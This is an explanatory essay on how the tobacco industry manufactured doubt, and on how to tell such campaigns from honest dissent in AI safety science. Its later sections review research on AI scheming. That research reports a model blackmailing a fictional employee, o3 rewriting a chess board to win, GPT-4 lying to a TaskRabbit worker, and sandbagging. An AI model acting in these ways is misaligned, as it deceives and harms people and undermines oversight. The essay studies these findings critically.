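# Warning signs of strategically manufactured doubt in AI safety science

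## How the tobacco industry manufactured doubt, and what AI safety science studies

A person or organisation manufactures doubt by producing or spreading doubt about a scientific finding to protect an interest, whether or not the finding is sound. The best-known case is the campaign that American cigarette companies began in the winter of 1953, after medical researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. Researchers have since described similar conduct by producers of sugar, coal, lead, pesticides and other goods. Honest dissent is disagreement intended to improve understanding of a question. It can look much like manufactured doubt from a distance, and honest dissenters are often wrong.

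AI safety science is the study of what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they behave and what harm they might cause. The companies that build the most capable systems conduct or fund much of this research, and they have a lot of money at stake in the results. It is therefore reasonable to look for warning signs, meaning observable features that are more common in manufactured doubt than in honest dissent. However, a stake in the results does not prove a campaign to manufacture doubt. People who warn about AI also have interests, such as funding and reputation, so the same signs must count against them as against the companies.

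### The cigarette companies' campaign

Evidence against cigarettes had been building for three years when the tobacco companies acted. In 1950, one team in London and another in the United States reported that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In 1953, the American researcher Ernst Wynder found that tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice. Meanwhile, *Reader's Digest* had brought the news to a mass audience, cigarette sales had dipped, and tobacco shares had fallen.

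In mid-December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December and PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th. Trinity College's *Fake News* explains the difference by describing two meetings on consecutive days, the first among the executives alone, with only Liggett missing, and the second with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. A Hill & Knowlton memo of 24 December, which PBS reproduces, calls the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations". The companies also agreed not to suggest to customers that their own cigarettes were less risky than their rivals'.

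On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that nobody had proved cigarettes to be one, and that the statistics could equally implicate other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The archive copy, *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, lists fourteen sponsors, including tobacco growers' and warehouse associations.

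The Frank Statement differs from scientific caution in what its sponsors already knew, though a cautious scientist could have signed some of its sentences in January 1954. A federal court later found that the companies had by then documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, written to defend that judgment before the Supreme Court, describes this finding and the court's account of how the companies maintained for more than forty years that the link between smoking and disease was an "open question". A senior Philip Morris executive later said the purpose was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

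The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to Tobacco Tactics, Hill & Knowlton ran it from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. The committee rarely supported work that might tie smoking to cancer. In 1958 someone at Liggett & Myers, the company that had skipped the Plaza meeting, wrote that the constant "not proven" statements had "thoroughly discredited" the committee. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, summarised a forthcoming report on smoking by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, and weighed the damage it might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as a sign that top executives knew by then that smoking was dangerous. The report came out in January 1964, and in March the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research, which lasted until the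 companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

In 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson drafted a plan to put defensive editorial text into cigarette advertisements, and explained it in a line that is now widely quoted: "Doubt is our product, since it is the best means of competing with" the facts already in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess about who wrote the memo. The memo is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It is one firm's advertising proposal, and the writer may have believed in the product, since he or she also hoped that a controversy would give the company an opening to put across "the real facts".

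A memo from 1972 is better evidence of a shared policy. Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint publicity body, described a single strategy that the whole industry had followed for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him summarising it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The companies' later behaviour in court fits that description. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reported the historian Robert Proctor's observation that they argued everyone had always known smoking was bad, so a smoker who fell ill had only himself to blame. Earlier, when the threat was lost sales rather than damages, they had stressed how little anyone knew.

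Tobacco was probably not the first industry to manufacture doubt, although *Social Studies of Science and denialism* gives the usual account, in which other industries later adopted the cigarette campaign as their playbook. The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943. When the tobacco committee started in 1954, it hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes only that the move put him in a position to pass on what he knew. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further and credits sugar with inventing many of the methods. Tobacco's prominence in the literature owes a lot to its surviving documents.

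### Why the record exists

Almost everything above about the companies' purpose, as opposed to their public conduct, comes from documents they never meant to publish. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that served Brown & Williamson, took some of the company's papers. They leaked to Congress, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In July 1995 the medical journal JAMA introduced a series of articles drawn from these and related documents. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) describes the documents as a first look at the industry's inner workings. Lawsuits then forced the companies to release far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library came to hold 14 million tobacco company documents.

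The effect on public health was large. Until then, many officials had treated the companies as partners in voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing. Nobody could have learned the industry's motives from the agreements themselves, but a 1989 planning document, which *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses, showed that the industry had known such agreements did not work and had promoted them to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

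The documents were also central to the legal case. The federal trial lasted nine months and had nearly 14,000 exhibits, and in 2006 the court found that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for more than fifty years. The Department of Justice's brief is advocacy, since the department is a party to the dispute, but the companies' own lawyer told the judges on appeal that the companies had not challenged any finding of fact.

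The historical sample is biased because historians can describe in detail only the campaigns that somebody exposed, usually after injured people sued and won access to the files. A campaign that worked, or one in an industry that nobody has sued, would be missing from the literature. No archive on the scale of the tobacco industry's exists for AI companies, and observers cannot infer from its absence what such an archive would contain.

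### Two catalogues of tactics

Two research groups have compiled lists of tactics from the case histories. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a conservative American think tank, together with associated scientists who played down global warming. They first listed each deceptive tactic they found in tobacco documents, books, journal articles and investigative journalism, then worked through the other four cases, adding tactics and widening definitions as they went. They ended with 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case. The table below sets these five beside their closest matches in the second group's list.

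In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science and its use in policy. They found 17 through database searches, 18 in the bibliographies of other works, 27 through expert recommendations and 6 through web alerts. They coded the texts line by line, starting with six categories from an earlier paper and adding new ones where those did not fit. Their model divides 5 broad strategies into 19 narrower ones, and those into 64 specific practices. It covers eight sectors: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco.

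| Tactic in all five of Goldberg and Vandenberg's cases | What it involves | Nearest entry in Legg and colleagues' typology |
|---|---|---|
| Attack study design | Stressing flaws in an unwelcome study that barely affect its result | Attacking the methods of unfavourable science |
| Gain support from reputable individuals | Recruiting scientists, doctors, politicians or journals to defend the preferred account | Recruiting, funding and training people as trusted scientific voices |
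| Misrepresent data | Cherry-picking, designing studies to fail, or diluting a finding in a pooled analysis | Controlling study design and analysis; misrepresenting evidence |
| Use hyperbolic or absolutist language | Speaking in certainties, or sorting work into "sound" and "junk" science | Adopting the "junk science" and "sound science" labels |
| Influence government or laws | Getting inappropriately close to regulators and pressing for favourable policy | Meeting policymakers; shaping the rules on what evidence they use |

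Legg and colleagues describe five broad strategies that companies use to influence science and its use in policy. Companies try to influence which studies researchers carry out and publish. They also try to influence how others interpret the results. They try to spread favourable findings and limit the reach of unfavourable ones. Coca-Cola, for example, created a Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, whose statements on nutrition reached health professionals under the institute's name. Companies lobby for policymaking procedures that favour the evidence they hold. Finally, they build trust in themselves as scientific partners, or hide their involvement where their name would damage credibility. Together, these strategies increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of favourable science and reduce all four for other science.

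Every one of the eight sectors used at least four of the five broad strategies. (The paper's text and table differ on which strategy was not universal. In the text, only five sectors built trust in this way; in the table, all eight did, and only five reshaped policymaking.) Tobacco companies used all 19 of the narrower strategies, chemical manufacturers 18, drug companies 16, mining companies 12 and gambling companies 10. These counts are a poor way to rank the industries' honesty, because they partly reflect how many documents lawyers have obtained. Legg and colleagues note that litigation had opened the files of the tobacco, chemical and drug industries, while evidence on gambling and mining was only beginning to emerge.

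Goldberg and Vandenberg also depend on legal discovery, and they acknowledge more limitations. They chose cases that were already well documented instead of carrying out a systematic review, and they often had to infer intent from the wording of earlier accounts. They define manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts, which is narrower than the definition at the start of this section. Their definition fits tobacco, but it would exclude a company that spreads doubt about a weakly supported AI risk result, even if the company's only motive is to protect a product launch.

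The five shared tactics appear in five hand-picked cases, which shows that they are common among known offenders. It doesn't show that they work or that honest people avoid them, so it doesn't support Goldberg and Vandenberg's claim that these tactics are the most effective and together give the strongest indication of manufactured doubt. Neither catalogue includes a comparison group of scientific disputes in which both sides were sincere. Almost any organised group, health charities included, recruits respected supporters, criticises the other side's methods and talks to legislators. The lists are therefore best used as a guide to where to look. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept part of this criticism, writing that some of the 28 tactics have legitimate uses, that advocates with strong evidence sometimes exaggerate too, and that hiding information should weigh more than holding a one-sided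 conference.

Goldberg and Vandenberg also distinguish people who manufacture doubt from those who perpetuate it, knowingly or not. The second group can include journalists, bloggers and officials. This distinction is useful for AI because most people learn about the science second-hand. A newspaper columnist who repeats a misleading claim about a test result may be sincere. Manufacturers of doubt also don't have to be companies. Goldberg and Vandenberg give the example of the US Department of Defense, which contaminated drinking water with a rocket-fuel chemical, giving the federal government its own interest in playing down the danger.

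### What AI safety science studies

AI safety science studies AI models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of data. These models can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable models.

Much of the field's evidence comes from AI evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities and behaviour. To test whether a model could help criminals break into company networks, for example, testers might build a simulated network, give the model the tools a human intruder would have, and count how often it gets in over many attempts. They may compare the count with the performance of human experts or with a threshold the developer set in advance. To test a tendency, they might give the model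 a job it cannot honestly finish, perhaps because a file is missing, and check whether it reports the problem or invents a result.

The scores depend heavily on choices that look like technical details. Testers decide how many attempts, how much time and which tools the model gets, how carefully to word the instructions, and whether to switch off the safeguards that ordinary users would meet. A low score on the break-in test may mean that the model cannot break in, that the testers did not try very hard to make it do so, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Good researchers often disagree about such choices for honest reasons, but somebody who wanted a reassuring number could make the same choices on purpose.

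When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. This developer-written document is often an outsider's main source on how a new model did in safety tests. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Some are non-profit groups, such as METR in the United States, and some are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Their assessments are the closest the field has to independent ones, but they generally need the developer to give them access to anything beyond the public version of a model.

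### Two differences from tobacco

That need for permission is the first big difference from the tobacco case. The cigarette companies knew more than the public did about what was in their product, but they could not stop anyone from studying it, because researchers could buy cigarettes in a shop. The decisive evidence that smoking kills came from outside the industry and without its help. The London team interviewed patients in twenty hospitals, and Wynder tested tar on mice.

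Frontier AI developers own the models that safety researchers study and much of the data about them. Outsiders can query released models and can more closely examine those whose parameters are available for download. For other models, the developer controls access to the parameters, training data, unreleased versions, usage records and in-house test results. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this from thieves and rivals, but the effect on outside science is the same whatever the reason. A cigarette maker that disliked a finding had to dispute it in public, which left evidence. An AI developer may be able to prevent a finding by not running a test or not granting access, and either decision may leave nothing for outsiders to see. This also hurts honest developers, who can't easily prove that they are holding nothing back.

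The timing of the harm is different too. In 1953 lung cancer patients were already in hospital, and epidemiologists could count them. Researchers can also count some harms from AI, such as frauds and bad medical advice. But many of the harms in dispute have not happened, such as a model giving a terrorist decisive help with a biological weapon, or a system escaping its operators' control. The evidence on those consists of test scores, experiments in artificial settings, and arguments about what those results imply for conditions that do not exist yet.

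The phrase "not proven" became steadily less defensible when cigarette companies used it, but it is often accurate for AI risks. A developer's scientist who uses it may be reporting the state of the evidence. Many assurances that a model is safe are also unproven, and a person who overstates a danger runs little risk that next year's mortality figures will reveal the error.

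## Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Records such as the cigarette companies' memos make it fairly easy to say who manufactured doubt. Most disputes leave no such records, so people may instead judge critics by what they are trying to achieve, whether their research breaks accepted rules, or how much damage the doubt does. These criteria often lead to different conclusions about the same person.

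### Three definitions and the cases they get wrong

One way to separate political scepticism from intellectual scepticism is by intent. The intellectual sceptic wants to understand the question better, whereas the political sceptic wants some other outcome, such as escaping a regulation. This distinction is hard to apply because one statement can serve both aims. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, the tobacco-control researcher Michael Siegel says that he testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities and then publicly criticised anti-smoking groups for inaccurate claims about second-hand smoke. He says he did so to protect scientific integrity and the movement's long-term credibility. Protecting a movement's credibility is a political aim, so a strict intent test would count him as a political sceptic, even though he was trying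 to get the science right.

A second approach is to ignore motives and check whether the research behind the doubt breaks accepted standards. This works well for bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, report that 90 per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This violated the standard that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being tested, which an expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program had spelled out. But the approach misses sponsors who fund competent research on other causes of a disease to draw attention away from their product. It also wrongly flags honest people who are hasty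 or bad at statistics.

The remaining option is to judge doubt by its effects. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* partly does this, arguing that outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to damage knowledge. It identifies skewed science and effective public dissemination as the two core ingredients of such dissent. But defining manufactured doubt by its effects would wrongly include the South African case. President Thabo Mbeki came to distrust mainstream research on HIV and AIDS because he suspected the scientists of racism, and he turned to scientists outside the mainstream. Furman, in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of a book on scientific dissent, puts the toll at 330,000 avoidable deaths, but describes a case of mistrust in which nobody was protecting a product. The definition would also exclude any campaign that failed.

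In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort critics by what they conclude, distinguishing denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They then group the arguments by the mistake they see in each. They promise in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but later say they cannot comment in good faith on ulterior motives. The later passage is the better guide, because a person can sincerely deny a risk altogether and a lobbyist can express measured doubts.

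The word "manufactured" implies a purpose, so the definition has to include intent. It helps to narrow that purpose from "any outcome other than understanding" to protecting an interest, though Siegel remains a borderline case, since a movement's credibility is a kind of interest. Breaches of research standards are then evidence that doubt was manufactured, and bad effects are a reason to care, but neither settles whether it was manufactured, and manufactured doubt can still be correct.

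### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner asked when dissent harms the growth of knowledge, whatever the dissenter's motives. They started from a case in which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

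The offer looks wrong, but they found it surprisingly hard to say why. Rewarding only one result doesn't explain it, because scientists normally set out to get a particular result. Nor does the political motive behind it, because impure motives such as fame and money can help science by spreading researchers over more lines of inquiry. Dissenters who cared only about politics or profit probably would do harm, but some climate sceptics believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove that a scientist has no interest in the truth.

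Biddle and Leuschner therefore turn to inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. They take an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner: people should demand stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug costs more. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

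1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science. People who wrongly reject the link between smoking and cancer may die of it.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards, as the choice of an insensitive rat did.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense. A producer suffers if scientists wrongly call its product harmful, and the public suffers if they wrongly call it safe. Every study trades one error against the other, and these studies make the trade in the producer's favour.
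4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people, so those who gain from the trade do not pay for it.

The list doesn't mention knowledge, and Biddle and Leuschner recognise that they need to connect the two. They imagine someone publishing shoddy work against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. Physicists would ignore it and carry on as before. Shoddy work on climate gets attention because powerful people find it useful. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick published a paper attacking the "hockey stick" graph, in which Michael Mann and two colleagues had shown a sharp recent rise in Northern Hemisphere temperatures. McIntyre and McKitrick had used an incorrect version of the data. Their second paper, in 2005, blamed the graph's shape on a statistical convention, but Biddle and Leuschner say this paper discarded a real warming pattern as noise. Climate scientists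 rejected both papers, but a US senator used the first to argue against a climate bill. After a newspaper article about the dispute, a congressman demanded extensive records from Mann, who called replying "a major time sink".

The first kind of harm is wasted time, which is well documented in the hockey stick case. The second is fear, which may lead scientists to avoid a topic or soften their conclusions. The evidence for this is weaker. IPCC reports have tended to underestimate carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise, and a few scientists have said that they hold back to avoid attack, but scientists are also cautious by professional habit. Biddle and Leuschner concede that the question needs more research, and say that their conditions predict harm only in societies where networks of think tanks, newspapers and politicians will spread such work.

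Two of the conditions apply to AI fairly easily. If a model really can help someone build a weapon, rejecting that finding could be disastrous, and the harm would fall mainly on people other than the developer. The second condition is harder to apply. Toxicologists could point to a written rule about laboratory animals, but AI evaluators still disagree about how hard to push a model before reporting that it lacks an ability, so a critic who departs from one laboratory's practice has not necessarily violated an established standard. The third condition also counts only errors that favour producers, so it does not cover people who exaggerate a danger.

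### The objection that such tests silence good critics

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose 2018 book Furman reviews, think that nobody has found a reliable test for bad dissent. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* describes their objections to the four conditions and tries to answer them. One objection is that the conditions miss obvious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who call childhood vaccines dangerous, act against the interests of drug companies, so they do not favour producers at the public's expense. Even climate denial hurts producers of alternative energy. A test that misses HIV denial is of limited use, though Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they offered sufficient conditions and never claimed to cover every case.

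Another objection is that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. In the hockey stick dispute, for example, they disagreed about what was signal and what was noise. A judge would have to settle the scientific argument before applying the test.

The most serious objection is that any such test will also exclude people whom science needs. According to Furman, the obvious rule of distrusting scientists with money at stake would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC with investments in alternative energy. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather work on public trust, because they think a society that trusts its scientists can tolerate plenty of bad dissent.

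Siegel's story shows that the danger is real. He says that after he criticised the claims about second-hand smoke, people in his own movement accused him of taking tobacco money, and the managers of an email discussion list expelled him. This is his own account, but a community that had rightly learned to look for industry agents could easily have mistaken a colleague for one. AI policy may have a milder version of this problem. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes meetings at which people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts about superhuman AI. Salvaggio calls the people who worry about AI well-meaning experts.

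Miller tries to preserve the idea behind the four conditions by proposing three new ones. Dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or uses unworkable thresholds of evidence. The threshold condition is the most useful. Scientists could reasonably have set the usual cut-off for statistical significance at 6 per cent instead of 5, but a cut-off of 45 per cent would accept results barely better than chance. Researchers also may not design a study so that an unwelcome result cannot appear. In one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn were dead after eight days. In the next, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds.

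Miller's other conditions are harder to apply. HIV deniers say the treatment causes the disease, so they and their opponents disagree about which policy puts patients at unfair risk. Miller proposes adopting whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but this reopens much of the original dispute.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that no test is good enough to decide who may speak, but one can be good enough for smaller decisions, such as whether to ask a critic for data, check who paid for a study, or repeat an experiment. These steps do little harm to an honest critic. Their objection does rule out treating a warning sign as an answer to the critic's argument.

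### Funding and the genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A tobacco company can pay for a correct calculation. If readers can check every step of an argument themselves, the sponsor's identity is irrelevant to whether the argument is sound, and a critic who raises it is changing the subject.

Readers can rarely check everything behind an experiment. They do not see the tests that the researchers considered and dropped, or the results that the sponsor withheld, so they have to rely on the researchers' judgement and candour. A sponsor's stake in the result is a reason to expect errors in its favour, so knowing who funded the work helps readers estimate how far to trust the parts they cannot check.

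The bisphenol A studies show both the value and the limit of comparing results by funder. The difference between industry-funded and government-funded results could not show which side was wrong, since government-funded researchers might have leaned towards finding harm. But it gave outsiders a reason to compare the methods, and they found a problem with the type of rat used in the industry studies. That objection would hold no matter who had funded the work.

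### How much a warning sign tells

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a warning sign. It is the share of campaigns that show the sign, divided by the share of honest disputes that show it. To update a probability, express it as odds and multiply:

odds of a campaign after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 disputes about the safety of a product involve a campaign. Suppose also that critics attack the design of an unwelcome study in 80 per cent of campaigns and 40 per cent of honest disputes. The sign then appears in 80 campaigns and 360 honest disputes. Seeing it should raise the estimated probability of a campaign from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent (80 in 440), because the sign is just twice as likely in a campaign as in an honest dispute (a likelihood ratio of 2).

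Suppose a rarer sign, such as a secret payment to a supposedly independent critic, turns up in 30 per cent of campaigns and 1 per cent of honest disputes, a likelihood ratio of 30. Among 100 campaigns and 900 honest disputes, it would appear in 30 campaigns and 9 disputes, so finding it raises the probability of a campaign to 30 in 39, or about 77 per cent. Campaigns attack study design more often than they make secret payments, which helps explain why Goldberg and Vandenberg found that tactic in all five of their cases, but such an attack is much weaker evidence of a campaign.

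If an observer finds no secret payment, the probability that the doubt is manufactured falls only from 10 per cent to about 7, because most campaigns in this example show no such payment either.

The 77 per cent figure also depends heavily on the assumed rates. If secret payments occur in 3 per cent of honest disputes instead of 1, it drops to about 53 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and the catalogues of industry tactics cannot supply them because they lack a comparison group. Multiplying the ratios for several signs together is valid only if the signs occur independently within each group, and they often don't. A sponsor who hires scientists will probably hire publicists too, and anyone who thinks a study is bad is likely to attack both its design and its conclusions.

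### Three grades of evidence

Anyone who alleges manufactured doubt should say how strong the evidence is. Documented intent means that records show the purpose, as Fred Panzer's 1972 memo does for the tobacco industry. Documented conduct means that records show the act but not the purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's offer is an example of documented conduct, because nobody denies the $10,000, but the institute's director defended dispute as essential to scientific progress. The ladybird experiment is another example, unless somebody finds a note explaining the seventh day.

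When a developer's scientist uses the cigarette companies' phrase "not proven", the case only resembles an earlier one. Several independent resemblances might make a campaign of manufactured doubt more probable, but they don't document what anyone did or wanted.

### Three critics of AI risk research

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise attempts to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they examine how a forecaster might justify such an estimate. Insurers use records of similar past events, but there are none for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and many smaller impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament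 in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong general track record put it at 0.38 per cent.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally accurate, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse.

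Most of this is sound, and the spread of estimates supports it, but the scrutiny is one-sided. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and set aside reasons why they might understate it, because they think the burden of evidence lies on those who want restrictions. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, a claim they promised to argue for later. A reader rightly replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident whether a policy would raise or lower it.

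Uneven standards of this kind are a weak warning sign, since people with sincere convictions often apply them too. Other signs are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor show their reasoning, do not ask forecasters to stop publishing, and recommend, and largely agree with, an essay that defends assigning probabilities to unique events. They have also argued at length with informed opponents. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster and more dangerous progress, thanks them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* for the effort they put into several debates. A campaigner might welcome debates for the publicity, but would have less reason to write down points of agreement, as Kapoor and colleagues (2025) did in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Their work bears only a slight resemblance to manufactured doubt, and there is no further evidence of it here.

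*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on whether AI models "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Excited researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often these sign combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal.

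Summerfield and colleagues complain that scheming research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that implies more than they show. In a much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for robots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some moves as hacks when they were only unexpected. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that study's claim about one model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per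 cent of games.

These are specific faults that other researchers can check and fix. The paper's remark that a small, tight-knit community wrote most of the studies is less persuasive. It may be a reason to look for bias, but it is not a flaw in any experiment. The main warning sign present is the attack on study design, which has a weak likelihood ratio in the invented example. Several facts weigh against that sign. Summerfield and colleagues name studies they think were done well, including one by Anthropic with a strong control condition. They answer eight objections, concede that the ape comparison fails because AI is improving quickly, and say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They also work at the UK AI Security Institute, which has no obvious interest in making the danger look small.

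David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, criticised one of the same studies on television. In the study, Anthropic had AI models act as a company's assistant in a fictional scenario, and a model that learned of an employee's affair from an email used it for blackmail. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Sacks says the researchers changed the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He also says that blackmail was "really the only logical result", that the model was following a form of instruction, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

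Sacks has a point about the design. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Summerfield and colleagues had already noted. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But Sacks claims too much. The model could have failed at its goal instead of blackmailing anyone. Trying many prompts is a normal way to find out whether a failure is possible, and 200 attempts would undermine only a claim that the failure is common. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring at best, because outsiders see very little of what models do inside companies.

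Sacks makes nearly the same criticism of the blackmail study as Summerfield and colleagues, so the criticism itself cannot separate manufactured doubt from honest dissent. Sacks's manner shows more warning signs. He attributes a motive to the researchers without offering evidence for it, calls the study irresponsible, and does not say what a better test would look like. But he spoke under his own name, and Fox Business reports no hidden payment or coordination, so the only evidence of a campaign is that his remarks resemble one. His lack of caveats is also weaker evidence of manufactured doubt because a short television interview leaves little room for them, and honest guests omit them too.

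## Paying for research that suits the funder

A company can obtain a reassuring scientific literature without bribing scientists to lie. Commissioned contrarian work consists of studies ordered to counter an unwelcome finding. Industrial selection shifts a field's results by funding researchers whose honest methods already favour the company. Selective sharing means passing on only the genuine results that suit the sender. Distraction research is sound research that a company funds because it draws attention to other causes of the harm.

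Only commissioned work puts pressure on a scientist's conclusions, though people often call all of these practices bought science. The others can occur even when every researcher is honest and every published result is correct, so checking the studies for fraud won't detect them.

### The tobacco companies' research bodies

The Council for Tobacco Research, the cigarette companies' joint research body, paid for commissioned contrarian work and distraction research. Respected scientists sat on its advisory board, but they did not review everything it funded. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the companies' lawyers took direct responsibility for many funding decisions from 1966. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Lawyers helped choose and design the projects and publicise the results.

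Putting lawyers in charge helped the companies both to keep research away from people who sued them and to find friendly experts. A 1978 memo by Ernest Pepples, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, documents the intent to find such experts. He wrote that the special projects were "designed to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes the finding of Judge Gladys Kessler, who decided the federal case in 2006, that lawyers had "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

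The companies also commissioned work outside the council. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study from Japan linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies objected that he had misclassified some of his subjects, and they paid for a new Japanese study to support the objection. A law firm working for them managed the project, and an industry scientist supervised it. A tobacco consultant named Lee published the results in 1995 as sole author and acknowledged only financial support from tobacco companies. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data. He later reported that Lee had left out data that did not support the companies' argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

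A funder can benefit from distraction research without interfering with it. Tobacco law firms paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies supported his work because it gave them another cause of lung cancer to point to.

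Most of the council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). In 1986, the council could still point to more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools it had funded.

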